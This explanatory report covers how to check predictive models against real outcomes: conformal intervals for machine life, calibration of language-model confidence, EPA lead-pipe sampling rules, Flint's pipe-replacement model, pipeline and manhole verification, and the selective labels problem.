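A fitted curve also applies only to one model and one way of asking. Models tend to state higher percentages for answers presented as their own, so a team that changed its prompt to present answers this way would be applying the old curve to inflated figures. The curve can also stop fitting when a supplier replaces the model.

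### Margins of error for remaining machine life

A prediction that a bearing will last another 40 days can be wrong by a little or a lot, so it helps to know how far off it might be. Split conformal prediction puts a margin around the prediction, based on how large the model's past errors were. *Conformal Prediction Intervals for Remaining Useful Lifetime Estimation* (Javanmardi and Hüllermeier, 2022) applies this method to predictions of how long machines will last.

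They train a model on one part of the data and use it to predict n further cases whose outcomes they know. For each of these, they record the absolute error, the distance between the predicted and actual remaining life. They then sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the one with rank

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where α is the share of misses the user will accept and the brackets mean rounding up. That error, q, is the margin. The interval for a new machine runs from the prediction minus q to the prediction plus q.

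With 99 past errors and α = 0.1, the rank is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the margin is the 90th smallest error. If that error is 12 days, the 40-day prediction becomes an interval from 28 to 52 days.

If the new machine resembles the old ones, its still unknown error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a ranking with the 99 past errors. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the interval contains the true value. This holds even for a bad model, whose large past errors produce a wide margin. With only eight past errors, the formula sets the margin at the ninth smallest, which doesn't exist, so no finite margin can guarantee 90% coverage. At least nine past errors are needed for 90% coverage and 19 for 95%.

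The guarantee is that, averaged over cases, the interval contains the true value with a probability of at least 1 − α. Suppose 80% of a fleet does light work and the intervals cover 98% of those machines, while the other 20% does heavy work and the intervals cover 58%. The average is 90%, which meets the guarantee for α = 0.1, but someone who looks after only the heavy-work machines would find that the intervals miss the true value 42% of the time. The guarantee also averages over the possible sets of past errors. With 99 past errors, long-run coverage varies from one set to another around 90%, with a standard deviation of about three percentage points.

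The basic method gives every machine the same margin of error. Javanmardi and Hüllermeier tested it and several variants on C-MAPSS, a dataset of simulated turbofan engines run until failure. Their models' predictions were more accurate close to failure, so a single margin would be wider than necessary just when a planner most needs precision. One variant divides each past error by its predicted size, so that easier cases get narrower intervals. Another, conformalized quantile regression, trains models to predict low and high estimates of remaining life, then adjusts both using past errors. It produced the narrowest intervals on average.

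All of this requires exchangeability, meaning that the past cases and the new one could come in any order without changing the probabilities. Machine data can violate this condition even when the machines haven't changed, because many readings come from the same machine. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, measured the effect on C-MAPSS, using intervals with a coverage target of 95%. When they kept each engine's readings together, so that the past errors came from engines the model had not trained on, the intervals covered 96% of readings from new engines. When they split the readings at random, so that one engine could supply both training data and past errors, coverage fell to 90%. In the range of remaining life with the worst coverage, the random split reduced coverage from 90%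 to 78%.

The random split produced narrower intervals because the model had been trained on other readings from the same engines, so its errors were smaller than they would be on a new engine. An organisation that keeps sensor readings should therefore count machines, not rows, when working out how many past errors it has.

### When conditions change

Past errors provide little information about situations that have never occurred before. Lawal and colleagues tested this with seven engineering datasets, including concrete strength, power plant output and engine life. They trained and calibrated 12 methods on one range of conditions, then measured coverage in the same conditions, in a moderately different mix, and in conditions with little or no precedent in the training data.

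Averaged over the seven datasets, split conformal prediction, again with a target of 95%, covered 96% in the same conditions, 89% after the moderate change and 48% after the severe one. In the moderate case, coverage in the worst subgroup was 79%, so the shortfall was concentrated in particular cases.

Some of the severe failures were almost total. In one dataset, a model fitted to buildings with glazing ratios of at most 25% had to predict heating needs at a ratio of 40%. The intervals from split conformal prediction contained the actual value in only 3% of the new cases. The underlying model used decision trees, which give the same prediction for everything beyond the range they were fitted on. Two similar methods predicted an average of 22.8 kWh per square metre, the value they had learned for 25% glazing, but the actual average was 25.4. Split conformal prediction had set its margin of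 error using cases where the model was accurate, so the margin was far too small for the new ones.

Coverage fell much less under other severe changes. On turbofan engines with a fault type missing from the training data, split conformal prediction still covered 94%. In the one dataset of field measurements over time, models for calibrating a low-cost air-quality sensor were fitted on data up to the end of November and then applied through the winter. Conformalized quantile regression covered 86% to 93% of the hours in each month from December to March, compared with at least 93% of test hours from before December. Tests on data from before the winter did not show that coverage would drop.

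An organisation can monitor incoming data for signs of change, but this may not show how much the change matters. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) examined eight supply-chain tasks during the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. All eight went through the same change, yet the loss of coverage ranged from under 1% to over 70%. Standard indicators detected a change in every task, but their correlation with the loss was at most 0.19. Eight tasks are too few to establish a general rule, but they show that detecting a change can't replace recording new outcomes.

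Another option is weighted conformal prediction, which gives more weight to past cases that resemble the new one and returns no usable interval when too few do. In Lawal and colleagues' severe tests, it returned no usable interval for 85% of cases on average. On the turbofans, that figure was 37%, and the intervals for the remaining cases contained the true value 97% of the time. This could work well if engineers have time to handle the cases without usable intervals. On concrete older than any in the training data, the method returned usable intervals for only 3% of cases, and just 67% of those intervals contained the true value.

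Platt scaling has the same weakness. If a plant installs a new type of pump and the share of "95%" confidence recommendations that are right falls from 60% to 40%, the old formula will keep returning 60% until someone refits it with newer outcomes.

### Sending only low-confidence cases to review

Organisations can use confidence figures to decide which recommendations a person should examine. A team sets a threshold, accepts everything above it and reviews the rest. The team avoids reviewing the share of cases above the threshold, but it also accepts any errors among them.

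Suppose a model makes 1,000 recommendations. It states at least 90% confidence for 700 of them, and 85% of those are right. It states lower confidence for the other 300, and 55% of those are right. Reviewing only the 300 reduces the review work by 70%. If the reviewers find every mistake in that group, they catch 135 errors but miss the 105 in the 700 they didn't review. The confidence figures in this example are informative, since low-confidence recommendations are three times as likely to be wrong, but 44% of the errors still get through.

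A confidence threshold stops only errors that come with a low figure, so confident errors pass. In Kaddour and colleagues' tests, across all models and methods, 62% of the predictions for failed patches were 70% or higher, and only 11% of those for working patches were below 30%. Asking for a bug search reduced the share of failed patches rated 70% or higher from 72% to 45%, so a manager with a threshold of 70% would still accept almost half of the failed patches.

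Platt scaling doesn't change the order of cases in the queue, but it can show that the threshold is in the wrong place. If the corrected probabilities for the coding agent are all near 35%, a manager who requires 90% before accepting a patch will accept none of them. The manager loses the saving but avoids accepting patches that mostly fail.

The threshold may also be hard to adjust. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) reports that Qwen3-32B stated only eight different confidence values on one dataset, and more than half of its figures were exactly 95%. A threshold can't separate the cases marked 95%, so a team has to review all of them, review none, or choose among them by some other means. Weighting each digit the model might have written by its internal probability gave a finer ranking,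 but this requires access to those probabilities.

Agreement between repeated runs can be used instead of the model's stated confidence. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* ran four models on 200 questions and accepted an answer only when three runs agreed. This rule accepted answers to 54% to 62% of the questions, and 87% to 88% of those answers were right, 6 to 14 percentage points better than single runs. At those rates, an organisation with 1,000 such questions would avoid reviewing 540 to 620 of them but accept roughly 65 to 80 wrong answers. Repeating a run doesn't expose an error that the model makes every time.

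Routing also affects which outcomes the organisation records. If nobody checks the accepted cases, the organisation stops finding out whether high-confidence recommendations were correct, and can't tell whether its threshold still works.

### Training a model to state better probabilities

Developers can also try to correct the figures at the source. The reward described earlier, z − (c − z)², comes from *Beyond Binary Rewards* by Damani and colleagues (2025), whose method goes by the name RLCR. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward for stating confidence c is

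p − p(1 − c)² − (1 − p)c²

This is largest when c = p, so reporting the honest probability gives the highest expected reward. That reward is p², which rises with p, so choosing a worse answer whose correctness is easier to predict does not increase it. Training needs the outcome z for every answer, usually from an answer key.

Wang and colleagues tested RLCR and four related methods on Qwen3-8B, training on mathematics problems and testing on eight sets of mathematics questions and eight sets of other reasoning questions. They ran each method with and without the preparatory stage described earlier. In that stage, the target confidence for each example is halfway between the share of 50 attempts that got the question right and the result of that attempt, counted as 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If 20 of the 50 were right, a right answer gets a target of 0.7 and a wrong one 0.2.

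| Training of Qwen3-8B | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, other questions | AUROC, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Reward for right answers only | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| RLCR | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| Preparatory stage, then RLCR | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.71 |

Unlike Platt scaling, training can change the order of the figures, and here the AUROC rose and the ECE fell. The size of the AUROC gain is less certain for RLCR alone, because Wang and colleagues saw no rise during training. The improvement in calibration is clearer, but much of it didn't carry over to other kinds of question, and none of the five methods got the ECE below 0.17 outside mathematics. Questions about a utility's pumps are probably further from the training problems than these tests were, so a supplier's claim to have trained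 for calibration would still need checking against local outcomes.

Training can also fail. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) reports a preregistered attempt to train a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to state a confidence that matched how many of its ten attempts at a trivia question were right. The plan limited the training data to questions where the model's most common answer was correct, so nearly all the examples had high confidence. After training, the AUROC fell from 0.55 to 0.51, and accuracy fell from 57% to 50%.

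In a follow-up outside the registered plan, Cacioli put the other questions back. The AUROC rose to 0.77, but accuracy again fell to 50%. Almost all of the model's confidence figures were now either 5% or 95%. Of the answers marked 95%, 77% were right, and of those marked 5%, 22% were right. Relabelling the two figures as 77% and 22% would correct the calibration on these questions, but it would not help a reviewer find the roughly 114 wrong answers among the 498 marked 95%.

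## How can field data test a model's predictions?

Digging up a service line shows whether the model was right about that line. To find out how often the model is wrong, a utility has to inspect a sample of the lines it made predictions for, and the result depends heavily on how the utility chooses that sample.

### EPA's check on lead pipe inventories

US water systems have to list what each of their service lines is made of, so that they can replace the lead ones. They must also replace some galvanized steel lines, namely those that are or once were downstream of a lead line. If a system wrongly lists a lead line as non-lead, the line will probably stay in the ground. The rules that EPA (2024) summarises therefore require systems to test a sample of the lines they have listed as non-lead:

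1. Define the pool. It contains every line listed as non-lead, except lines with records of installation after lead was banned (June 1988 at the latest), lines that someone has already looked at in two places, and replacements for old lead or galvanized lines. A line that only a predictive model has classified as non-lead stays in the pool.
2. Find the sample size. A system with fewer than 1,500 lines in the pool inspects 20% of them. Larger systems inspect a number that rises slowly from 322 to 384, the figure for any pool above 50,000.
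3. Choose the lines at random, for example with a random number generator.
4. Look at the outside of each pipe in at least two places. The crew can dig, or look where the pipe is already visible, such as in a meter pit or where it enters the building. If the utility and the homeowner each own part of the line, the crew has to see both parts.
5. Tell the state about any line that turns out to need replacement, and which method had misclassified it.

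If a crew finds lead, the water system corrects its inventory and works out with the state whether the mistake is isolated or comes from the method. If the method is at fault, the system may have to move other lines back to "unknown" and investigate them another way. EPA's fact sheet doesn't set a number of errors at which an inventory fails, so the state has to judge.

The second inspection point matters because one small hole can miss lead elsewhere in the pipe. In Flint, crews used hydrovac trucks, which loosen the soil with a jet of water and suck it away to expose a short stretch of pipe. Route Fifty's *How a Feel-Good AI Story Went Wrong in Flint* (2019) reports that crews had missed some pieces of lead because the holes were small, and that in 2018 workers found lead in pipes that had seemed to be copper.

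Refusals can bias the sample. When an owner won't let the crew in, the system draws another line at random. If homes whose owners refuse are more likely to have lead, the sample will make the inventory look more accurate than it is.

### How much a clean sample shows

The larger sample sizes are within one line of those given by a standard survey formula, 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05² = 384, with a small reduction for smaller pools. A random sample of that size estimates a percentage to within about five points 95% of the time. That margin would be very wide for lead pipes, but a sample with no errors supports a much stronger claim.

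Suppose a share p of the lines listed as non-lead are really lead. A randomly chosen line then has a chance of 1 − p of being listed correctly, and the chance that all n lines in a sample are correct is

(1 − p)^n

To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample, set this chance to 5% and take logarithms:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

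p ≈ 3/n

If 300 inspections find no lead, a utility can say with 95% confidence that under 1% of the lines in the pool are lead. If 1% or more were lead, a sample of 300 would contain no lead lines less than 5% of the time. Finding no lead in 60 inspections supports only a claim of "under 5%", and a claim of "under 0.1%" requires 3,000 inspections that find none.

One lead pipe in the sample raises the bound from about 3/n to 4.7/n, and two raise it to 6.3/n. With 300 inspections, those bounds are 1.6% and 2.1%. A utility with a good inventory may still find lead in its sample. If 0.5% of its lines are lead, 300 inspections will find none only 22% of the time.

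For a pool of 50,000 lines, EPA's procedure calls for 381 inspections. If none finds lead, the upper bound on the share of lead lines is just under 0.8%, which still allows for about 390 of them. The 20% rule for small systems is weaker than it seems. If a pool of any size contains about a dozen lead lines, a 20% sample has roughly a 5% chance of missing them all. A dozen lines is 1.2% of a pool of 1,000 but 12% of a pool of 100.

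The bound applies only to the pool as a whole. If 1% of 10,000 lines are lead, all 100 of them could be in one neighbourhood of 200 homes, where half the homes would have a lead pipe. The bound also assumes that the crew recognises every lead pipe it inspects. If inspections catch only 80% of lead pipes, 300 clean inspections support a bound of 1.25% rather than 1%.

The sample must also be random. EPA's 2026 draft advice describes a hypothetical water system operator who has seen over 200 service lines during repairs, in homes of all ages, and never found lead. If those lines were a random sample, the bound would be 1.5%. But pipes that need repairs may differ from the rest, so the formula doesn't apply here. In the example, the state accepts his signed statement as grounds for listing every line as non-lead, but the system must still inspect a random 20% of them.

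### Conditions for accepting a predictive model

That draft, EPA's *Service Line Inventories* (2026), encourages water systems to use predictive models, including AI, to classify pipes of unknown material if the responsible regulator approves. In the simplest method it describes, which hardly needs a model, the water system inspects a random sample of its unknown lines and, if none are lead, can list the rest as non-lead. The regulator sets the required confidence and precision. A water system can also do this one neighbourhood at a time, where a single builder built the homes in the same period. The bound then applies to each neighbourhood separately, so supporting "under 1%" in ten large neighbourhoods takes about 300 inspections in each.

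Under the draft, a system can also ask to skip the later validation if it tests its model before November 2027, does as many inspections as the validation rules require, and checks each line at two points. This would avoid testing the same lines twice. It is reasonable if the system doesn't also use those inspections to build the model, because a model's accuracy on the data used to build it doesn't show how well it predicts other lines.

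Massachusetts sets more detailed conditions. Under MassDEP's *Statistical and Predictive Modeling Guidance for Evaluating Unknown Service Lines* (2025), a water system needs the state environmental department's approval before it starts. It must build the model from its own records, not another town's, and choose the lines for its first investigation at random. It then holds back 20% of the lines with known materials to test the model.

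The system lists each line according to the model's probability. At 80% or more, it must list the line as lead. At 15% or less, it may list the line as free of lead and galvanized steel. Any line in between remains a possible lead line. If later work shows that more than 5% of the predictions are wrong, all the predicted lines can go back to "unknown".

A system can follow these thresholds exactly and still exceed the 5% error limit, unless most of its lines have probabilities much closer to 0 or 100%. If a model is well calibrated, 15% of the lines it scores at 15% are lead, which is three times the permitted error rate, and about 20% of the lines it scores at 80% are not lead.

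MassDEP requires field inspections for only 20% of the lines in the initial investigation. A water system may use records for the rest, although the department recommends inspecting wherever possible. A system with 1,000 service lines would have to investigate 200 and inspect 40 of them. If all 40 were clean, the upper bound on the error rate would be about 7%, while the limit for models that simply extrapolate from a random sample is 1%. The value of the other 160 lines as evidence would depend on the accuracy of their records. McDaniel (2017), who directed Flint's pipe replacement program, put the accuracy of that city's records at 64% in *FAST Start Program Update and Summary for 2017*.

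### What happened in Flint

Flint's crews found far fewer lead pipes after the city stopped using its model. According to Route Fifty, workers inspected 8,833 homes through 2017 and replaced lead or galvanized pipes at 6,228 of them, or 70%. In 2018 a new contractor, AECOM, stopped using the model's predictions. By mid-December, crews had explored 10,531 properties and found pipes to replace at 1,567, or 15%. An environmental group that had sued the city then negotiated a return to the model for 2019 (NRDC's *Flint Safe Water Case Update* gives the terms).

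Much else changed at the same time, so the model may not explain the whole difference between 70% and 15%. The 70% is also doubtful. The City of Flint's *6,229 Pipes Now Replaced in Flint through Mayor’s FAST Start Initiative* (2017) gives 6,229 as the total number of replacements since March 2016, so the 6,228 probably includes the previous year's work. McDaniel's figures for 2017, up to the end of November, are 5,487 replacements from 8,350 excavated addresses, or 66%. He also told Route Fifty that the rate was well above 80% in the last few months of that year.

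The model didn't choose all of those homes either. Abernethy and colleagues, who built it, write that it guided the hydrovac inspections but had less influence on which homes got replacements, because those choices were harder politically and logistically. According to McDaniel's presentation, the program started in the neighbourhoods with the most lead. In the 2016 pilot, before the researchers joined, the city chose 36 homes without machine learning, using risk factors such as high lead levels in the water, and found hazardous pipes at 33. That 92% hit rate was higher than the program's rate in any later year.

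The selection rule also changed in 2018, when the mayor asked AECOM to work in every ward, and later to dig at every house in certain areas, so that residents would not wonder why the crew had skipped them. From January to August, contractors dug at 1,220 homes in the Second Ward and found lead at 46. In the Fifth Ward, where the model put the chance of lead at about 80%, they dug at only 163 homes and found it at 156. But the city's records, the known history of construction and the results of earlier digs also pointed to the older centre of the city. The 2018 results therefore compare choosing likely homes with deliberately spreading the work around, and they don't show that a machine learning model was the only way to choose well.

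By 2018 there were also fewer lead pipes left to find. Flint finished its pipe replacement program in the summer of 2026, so we can now estimate how many remained. The City of Flint's *Flint Reaches Historic Milestone* reports about 31,930 excavated addresses: 11,600 where crews replaced the lines, 18,950 with copper lines, and 1,380 where crews cut and capped the lines. Michigan Public's *End of the Line* (2026) counts the capped lines as lead. Some may have been copper, because the city says it disconnected properties where the owner refused access or could not be found.

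Subtracting the work done through 2017 leaves about 23,100 addresses, with 5,400 to 6,800 hazardous lines among them. The next table uses these numbers to estimate what other ways of choosing 10,531 homes would have achieved. Its cost formula comes from *Getting the Lead Out* (Webb, Abernethy and Schwartz, 2020), which puts a replacement at $5,000 and a needless excavation at $3,000. With a hit rate of r, the cost per replaced line is $5,000 + (1/r − 1) × $3,000.

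| How the city might have chosen 10,531 homes in 2018 | Hit rate | Cost per replaced line |
|---|---|---|
| As it actually did | 15% | $22,200 |
| At random from the remaining addresses | 23% to 29% | $12,300 to $14,900 |
| With perfect knowledge of every pipe | 51% to 64% | $6,700 to $7,900 |

Even a perfect model could not have maintained a 70% hit rate over that many digs, because there weren't enough hazardous pipes left. The city's method still did worse than choosing addresses at random. These figures are rough, since some of the 10,531 digs may have been second visits to the same home, and cheap hydrovac inspections would lower the costs.

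### Better comparisons from the same digs

Because AECOM ignored the model, its crews produced useful outcome data for homes that the model had not selected. Webb and colleagues compared those outcomes with the hit rates that the model, trained only on data from before 2018, predicted for each voting precinct. The precincts listed are the five where crews dug most, followed by the three with the highest predictions among those where crews dug at all.

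| Precinct | Digs in 2018 | Predicted hit rate | Actual hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 417 | 14% | 0% |
| 10 | 346 | 20% | 3% |
| 48 | 318 | 35% | 35% |
| 22 | 267 | 5% | 0% |
| 9 | 217 | 23% | 5% |
| 27 | 6 | 91% | 100% |
| 39 | 10 | 85% | 87% |
| 28 | 58 | 84% | 100% |

(The 87% for precinct 39 must contain a small mistake, because no number of hits in ten digs gives that figure.)

The model was good at separating precincts with a lot of lead from those with little, but its probabilities were less accurate. In the first five precincts, its probabilities implied about 302 hazardous lines, and crews found about 133. In the last three, they implied about 63, and crews found about 73. A city could have relied on the model to decide where to dig first, but would have budgeted for too many replacements in the outer precincts.

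The early training data may partly explain the overestimates. Route Fifty reports that the first crews went looking for lead, so a model built only on their results would overestimate how much there was elsewhere. The researchers asked for hydrovac inspections across the city to correct this, but there may not have been enough of them. Hydrovac inspections that missed lead in 2018 could also account for some of the difference, though they could hardly explain 417 digs that found no lead.

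Data from the following year allow a comparison within the same city and the same remaining stock of pipes. BlueConduit's *MLive* (2019), a company page that summarises a local news report, gives a hit rate of 64% for homes on the model's priority list and 3% for the other homes where crews dug that year. This large difference is much better evidence for the model than the drop between 2017 and 2018, but it doesn't show how well a simpler list would have done.

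The model's developers later sold their method through a company called BlueConduit. They were not neutral in 2018 either, since organisations with a legal settlement against the city had asked them to analyse AECOM's results, according to Michigan Public (2019). Their interests are a reason to look closely at the comparison, because the finding "70% with our model, 15% without it" also helps sell the method. They are not a reason to doubt the counts, which come from the crews and are public.

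An early prediction of the total number of hazardous service lines in Flint was much too high. City of Flint's *Number of Service Lines that Need Replacing in Flint Rises to 29,100* (2016) based its estimate on hydrovac inspections at 159 homes, which suggested that about 52% of all service lines were hazardous. The final count is at most 12,980 lines, or 41% of the addresses. A random sample of 159 has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way, which is not quite enough to explain the gap. Much of the difference in the totals would remain even with a perfect random sample, because the 2016 estimate covered roughly 56,000 service lines in a city where about a third of the homes were empty, whereas the replacement program served active water accounts.

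### Verification digs on pipelines

Oil and gas companies face a similar problem when they inspect pipelines. They send a tool through the pipe to find corrosion defects in the steel wall and estimate the depth of each one. The tool's supplier states how accurate these estimates are. API Standard 1163, from the American Petroleum Institute, sets out how to qualify such inspection systems and check their results, including by comparing them with field measurements. In a verification dig, a crew uncovers the pipe at a reported defect, measures the defect's depth directly, and compares it with the tool's estimate.

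A few misses are acceptable when testing whether a stated accuracy holds. Suppose the supplier claims that 80% of the depth estimates are off by no more than 10% of the wall thickness. If the claim is true and the operator digs at ten defects, about eight estimates should be that close. The chance of five or fewer would be about 3%, so that result would give the operator good grounds to reject the claim.

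Ten digs can reveal a very bad tool, but six or more close enough estimates would not confirm the supplier's claim. A tool that is accurate for only 60% of defects would still get at least six out of ten close enough 63% of the time. With 50 digs, the operator could reject the claim if 34 or fewer estimates were close enough, and the 60% tool would pass only about 10% of the time.

The measurement in the trench has its own error, which the operator has to allow for before attributing every difference to the tool. Operators also tend to dig where the reported corrosion is deepest, because those places may need repair anyway. The digs therefore reveal little about defects the tool missed.

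### Forecasts scored on later failures

Some predictions can be tested without digging because the failures are visible when they happen. As part of their work with the utility Con Edison on New York's power grid, Cynthia Rudin and colleagues ranked manholes by the risk of a serious event such as a fire or an explosion. They built the ranking from past records, then tested it on events from a later period that they had not used to build it.

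To run such a test, the utility fixes and dates the ranked list, waits for a set period, records every failure, and counts how many occurred near the top of the list. Fixing the list first prevents anyone from adjusting the model to fit the outcomes, even unintentionally. It also keeps out information recorded only after a failure, such as a repair note that a modeller might mistake for a warning sign.

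A utility can calculate a model's recall for manhole fires without inspecting a random sample of manholes, because fires get reported whether or not the model had flagged the manhole. This doesn't work for lead pipes, which can go unnoticed for decades.

Suppose a city has 50,000 manholes and 40 of them have a serious event in the following year. If 16 of those are in the top tenth of the list, recall is 40%, compared with about 10% for a randomly ordered list. Because there are so few events, the 95% interval for recall is wide, from about 26% to 55%. The hit rate is very low, at 16 of 5,000 manholes, mostly because serious events are rare. Inspecting 5,000 manholes might still be worthwhile if inspections are cheap and explosions are expensive.

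If crews inspect and repair the top 5,000 manholes on the list straight away, they will prevent some of the predicted fires, and the model will look less accurate than it is, especially if the repairs are good. The utility can avoid this by keeping the new list from its crews during the test period, but that may leave dangerous manholes unrepaired. Testing on a past year avoids both problems, provided that the modellers have not seen that year's outcomes and that the maintenance done that year did not depend on a similar list.

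### Comparison with a simpler rule

A hit rate of 70% is very good if 10% of all pipes are lead, but if 70% are lead, a crew would do as well by digging at random. The base rate is only the minimum comparison, because a utility without a model would probably start with the oldest homes. The model's value is therefore how much it improves on a list sorted by age.

Abernethy and colleagues compared their model with other statistical models, not with a rule that a foreman could apply. But their paper reports both the old city records and the crews' findings for 6,777 homes, so such a rule can be tested on those homes. About 78% of them had a hazardous line. Assuming that a line is hazardous unless the record lists only copper would have been right for 89% of the homes. The model was right for 92% of the 1,606 homes that the researchers held back to test it.

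Three points is a modest gain in accuracy, but the rule benefits from hindsight, because it treats "unknown" records as hazardous and 93% of those homes turned out to be. The model has a clearer advantage in ranking homes. Its AUROC was 0.94, compared with 0.83 for the rule, which can only sort homes into two groups. A city that can afford only 1,000 digs this year needs the ranking to decide where to dig, though one that plans to dig everywhere eventually may gain little from it. Both results come largely from homes that crews chose because they expected lead, so either method might do worse across the whole city.

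Abernethy and colleagues held back homes at random. Because neighbouring homes often have the same kind of pipe, this may have made the model look more accurate than it was, as with the siblings in the first Allegheny figures. Webb and colleagues describe a stricter split that keeps whole neighbourhoods together, and they warn that accurate predictions are easy to get without it.

A utility can compare its model with an age rule fairly cheaply by digging only where their lists differ. Suppose each method lists 500 homes, and 400 homes are on both lists. Those 400 add the same number of lead pipes to each list, so the crew only needs to dig at the 100 homes unique to the model's list and the 100 unique to the age list. If it finds lead at 45 of the first group and 25 of the second, the model finds 20 more lead pipes for every 500 digs, give or take about 13. If 300 of the shared homes also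 have lead, the overall hit rates are 69% and 65%. A supplier who quoted only the 69% would be crediting the model with 300 lead pipes that the age rule would also have found.

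## What goes wrong when outcomes are known only for the cases that were acted on?

A utility that digs only where its model recommends will learn of the model's false alarms but not the defects it missed. This is the selective labels problem. A case gets a recorded outcome, or label, only if someone chose to act on it, and people don't choose at random. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) describes it in bail hearings, where a court can't learn whether a defendant would return for trial unless the judge releases them. In medicine the same problem is called verification bias, which, according to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), arises when only selected patients get the test that settles whether they are ill. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists other fields with the problem, including lending, financial auditing and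 child welfare. The list isn't exhaustive, but it doesn't include machine maintenance, and the numbers for mains and pumps below are invented.

### A thousand water mains

Suppose a model scores 1,000 water mains and flags the 100 with the highest scores. Crews inspect those 100 and find that 40 are defective. The hit rate is 40%, but the utility doesn't know how many of the other 900 mains are defective. The model's recall could be anywhere from 4%, if all of them are, to 100%, if none are. The utility could find out by inspecting every main, but *Long-Term Pipeline Failure Prediction Using Nonparametric Survival Analysis* (2020) calls that extremely expensive.

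The utility therefore draws 90 of the 900 unflagged mains by lot, and crews find defects in 9 of them.

| | Mains | Inspected | Defects found | Estimated defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| Not flagged | 900 | 90 | 9 | 90 |
| All | 1,000 | 190 | 49 | 130 |

Recall is about 40/130, or 31%. Because the sample is small, anywhere from 5% to 18% of the unflagged mains could plausibly be defective. That means 48 to 161 missed defects and a recall between 45% and 20%.

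The model is still useful. About 13% of all the mains are defective, so 100 random inspections would have found about 13 defects instead of 40. But more than two thirds of the defects are probably still in the ground, and a manager who saw only the hit rate could have thought the job was mostly done. Pooling all 190 inspections would also be a mistake, because it would give a base rate of 26% (49 defects in 190 mains), twice the better estimate.

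### When a repair hides a correct warning

As with the manhole forecasts, repairs prevent failures that would have proved the model right, which can make it look much less accurate than it is. Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 pumps, and 40 of those would fail within a year without repairs. Another 27 of the 900 unflagged pumps fail. The model's real hit rate is 40%, and its real recall is 40/67, or about 60%.

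Now technicians service all 100 flagged pumps, which prevents 80% of the failures among them, so only 8 fail. Counting failures at the end of the year gives a hit rate of 8% and a recall of 8/35, or 23%. If servicing prevents 95% of failures, only 2% of the flagged pumps fail, compared with 3% of the unflagged ones, and the model seems to have ranked the pumps backwards.

The same record can also make a bad model look good. If no flagged pump fails, the supplier can claim that the warnings prevented 40 breakdowns, but the result would be the same if the model had flagged 100 healthy pumps.

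Technicians can recover some of the missing information by recording the condition of each part before they replace it. A worn bearing is evidence that the warning had a basis, but it doesn't show that the pump would have failed that year, since some worn bearings last for several more. Replacement also removes cases from the data used to build models. *Using Machine Learning to Assess the Risk of and Prevent Water Main Breaks* (2018) cites earlier work on extending pipe failure models to handle missing data from replaced pipes. If a utility deletes mains from its records when it replaces them, the old mains that remain are the ones that lasted, and a model fitted to those records will underestimate the risk of old mains breaking.

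### Retraining on the model's own inspections

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that a model fitted only to cases a person picked out estimates how likely the outcome is in such cases. A model fitted to past inspections therefore doesn't estimate how likely a defect is in any given main. If foremen send crews to old mains only after a complaint, the model will overestimate the risk in old mains nobody has complained about.

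Retraining can make such errors grow. Suppose a city has 1,000 mains in the north and 1,000 in the south, and 10% of the mains in each area are defective. In the first year, crews inspect 80 mains in the north and find 8 defective, and inspect 20 in the south and find 2 defective. If the utility's database counts every uninspected main as sound, the north seems to have four times as many defective mains as the south. The retrained model then recommends making all of the next 100 inspections in the north, where crews find 10 more defective mains. The north now has 18 known defective mains and the south has 2, so the north appears to have nine times as many.

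Counting only the inspected mains avoids this error, because both districts then have a defect rate of 10%. But 20 inspections in a district with that rate will find no defects about 12% of the time. The model could then estimate the southern risk at zero, and crews would stop going there, so no new results would correct the estimate. If the 20 inspections had found five defects by chance, crews would have gone back and later results would have brought the estimate down. An underestimate of a group's risk can therefore last indefinitely, whereas further inspections tend to correct an overestimate.

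*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a mathematical example of the same problem. In the example, only one kind of case scores high enough to be accepted, and every observed case of that kind has the same outcome, so the data never contradict the model. Retraining only on accepted cases can then produce a model arbitrarily far from the one that retraining with outcomes for every case would produce. Slides from IBM Research (2021) nevertheless describe updating on accepted cases alone as the most common approach.

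*Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* (2021), the paper that accompanies those slides, analyses how much loss an organisation should accept in order to learn. In the simplest version, all cases have the same unknown chance of success, and the organisation sees a case's outcome only if it accepts the case. The best policy is to accept cases as long as the estimated chance of success is above a threshold, which rises as outcomes accumulate. Early on, a case that looks like a small loss is worth accepting because its outcome will improve later decisions. This gives the utility a reason to keep inspecting some southern mains after poor early results.

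### Weighting by the chance of inspection

The estimate of 130 defects above came from weighting the defects that crews found. Crews were certain to inspect each flagged main, so each of the 40 defects found there counts once. Each unflagged main had a one in ten chance of inspection, so each of the 9 defects found there counts ten times. The total is 40 × 1 + 9 × 10 = 130. In general, each defect found counts as 1 divided by the chance that crews would inspect that main.

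So the random sample doesn't have to be spread evenly. Suppose 300 of the unflagged mains have middling scores and 600 have very low ones. The utility draws 60 from the first group and 30 from the second, and crews find 14 defects in the first sample and 1 in the second. The weights are 5 and 20, so the estimate is 14 × 5 + 1 × 20 = 90 missed defects, as before. With the same number of inspections, crews have found 15 defects instead of 9, and the estimate is slightly more precise.

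Organisations often want to apply this method to old records, where cases were not chosen for inspection at random. They then have to estimate each case's chance of inspection from recorded facts such as age, material and past leaks. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) treats selective labels as a missing data problem and notes that the classical methods assume "selection on observables", meaning that nothing outside the records affects both which cases are chosen and their outcomes.

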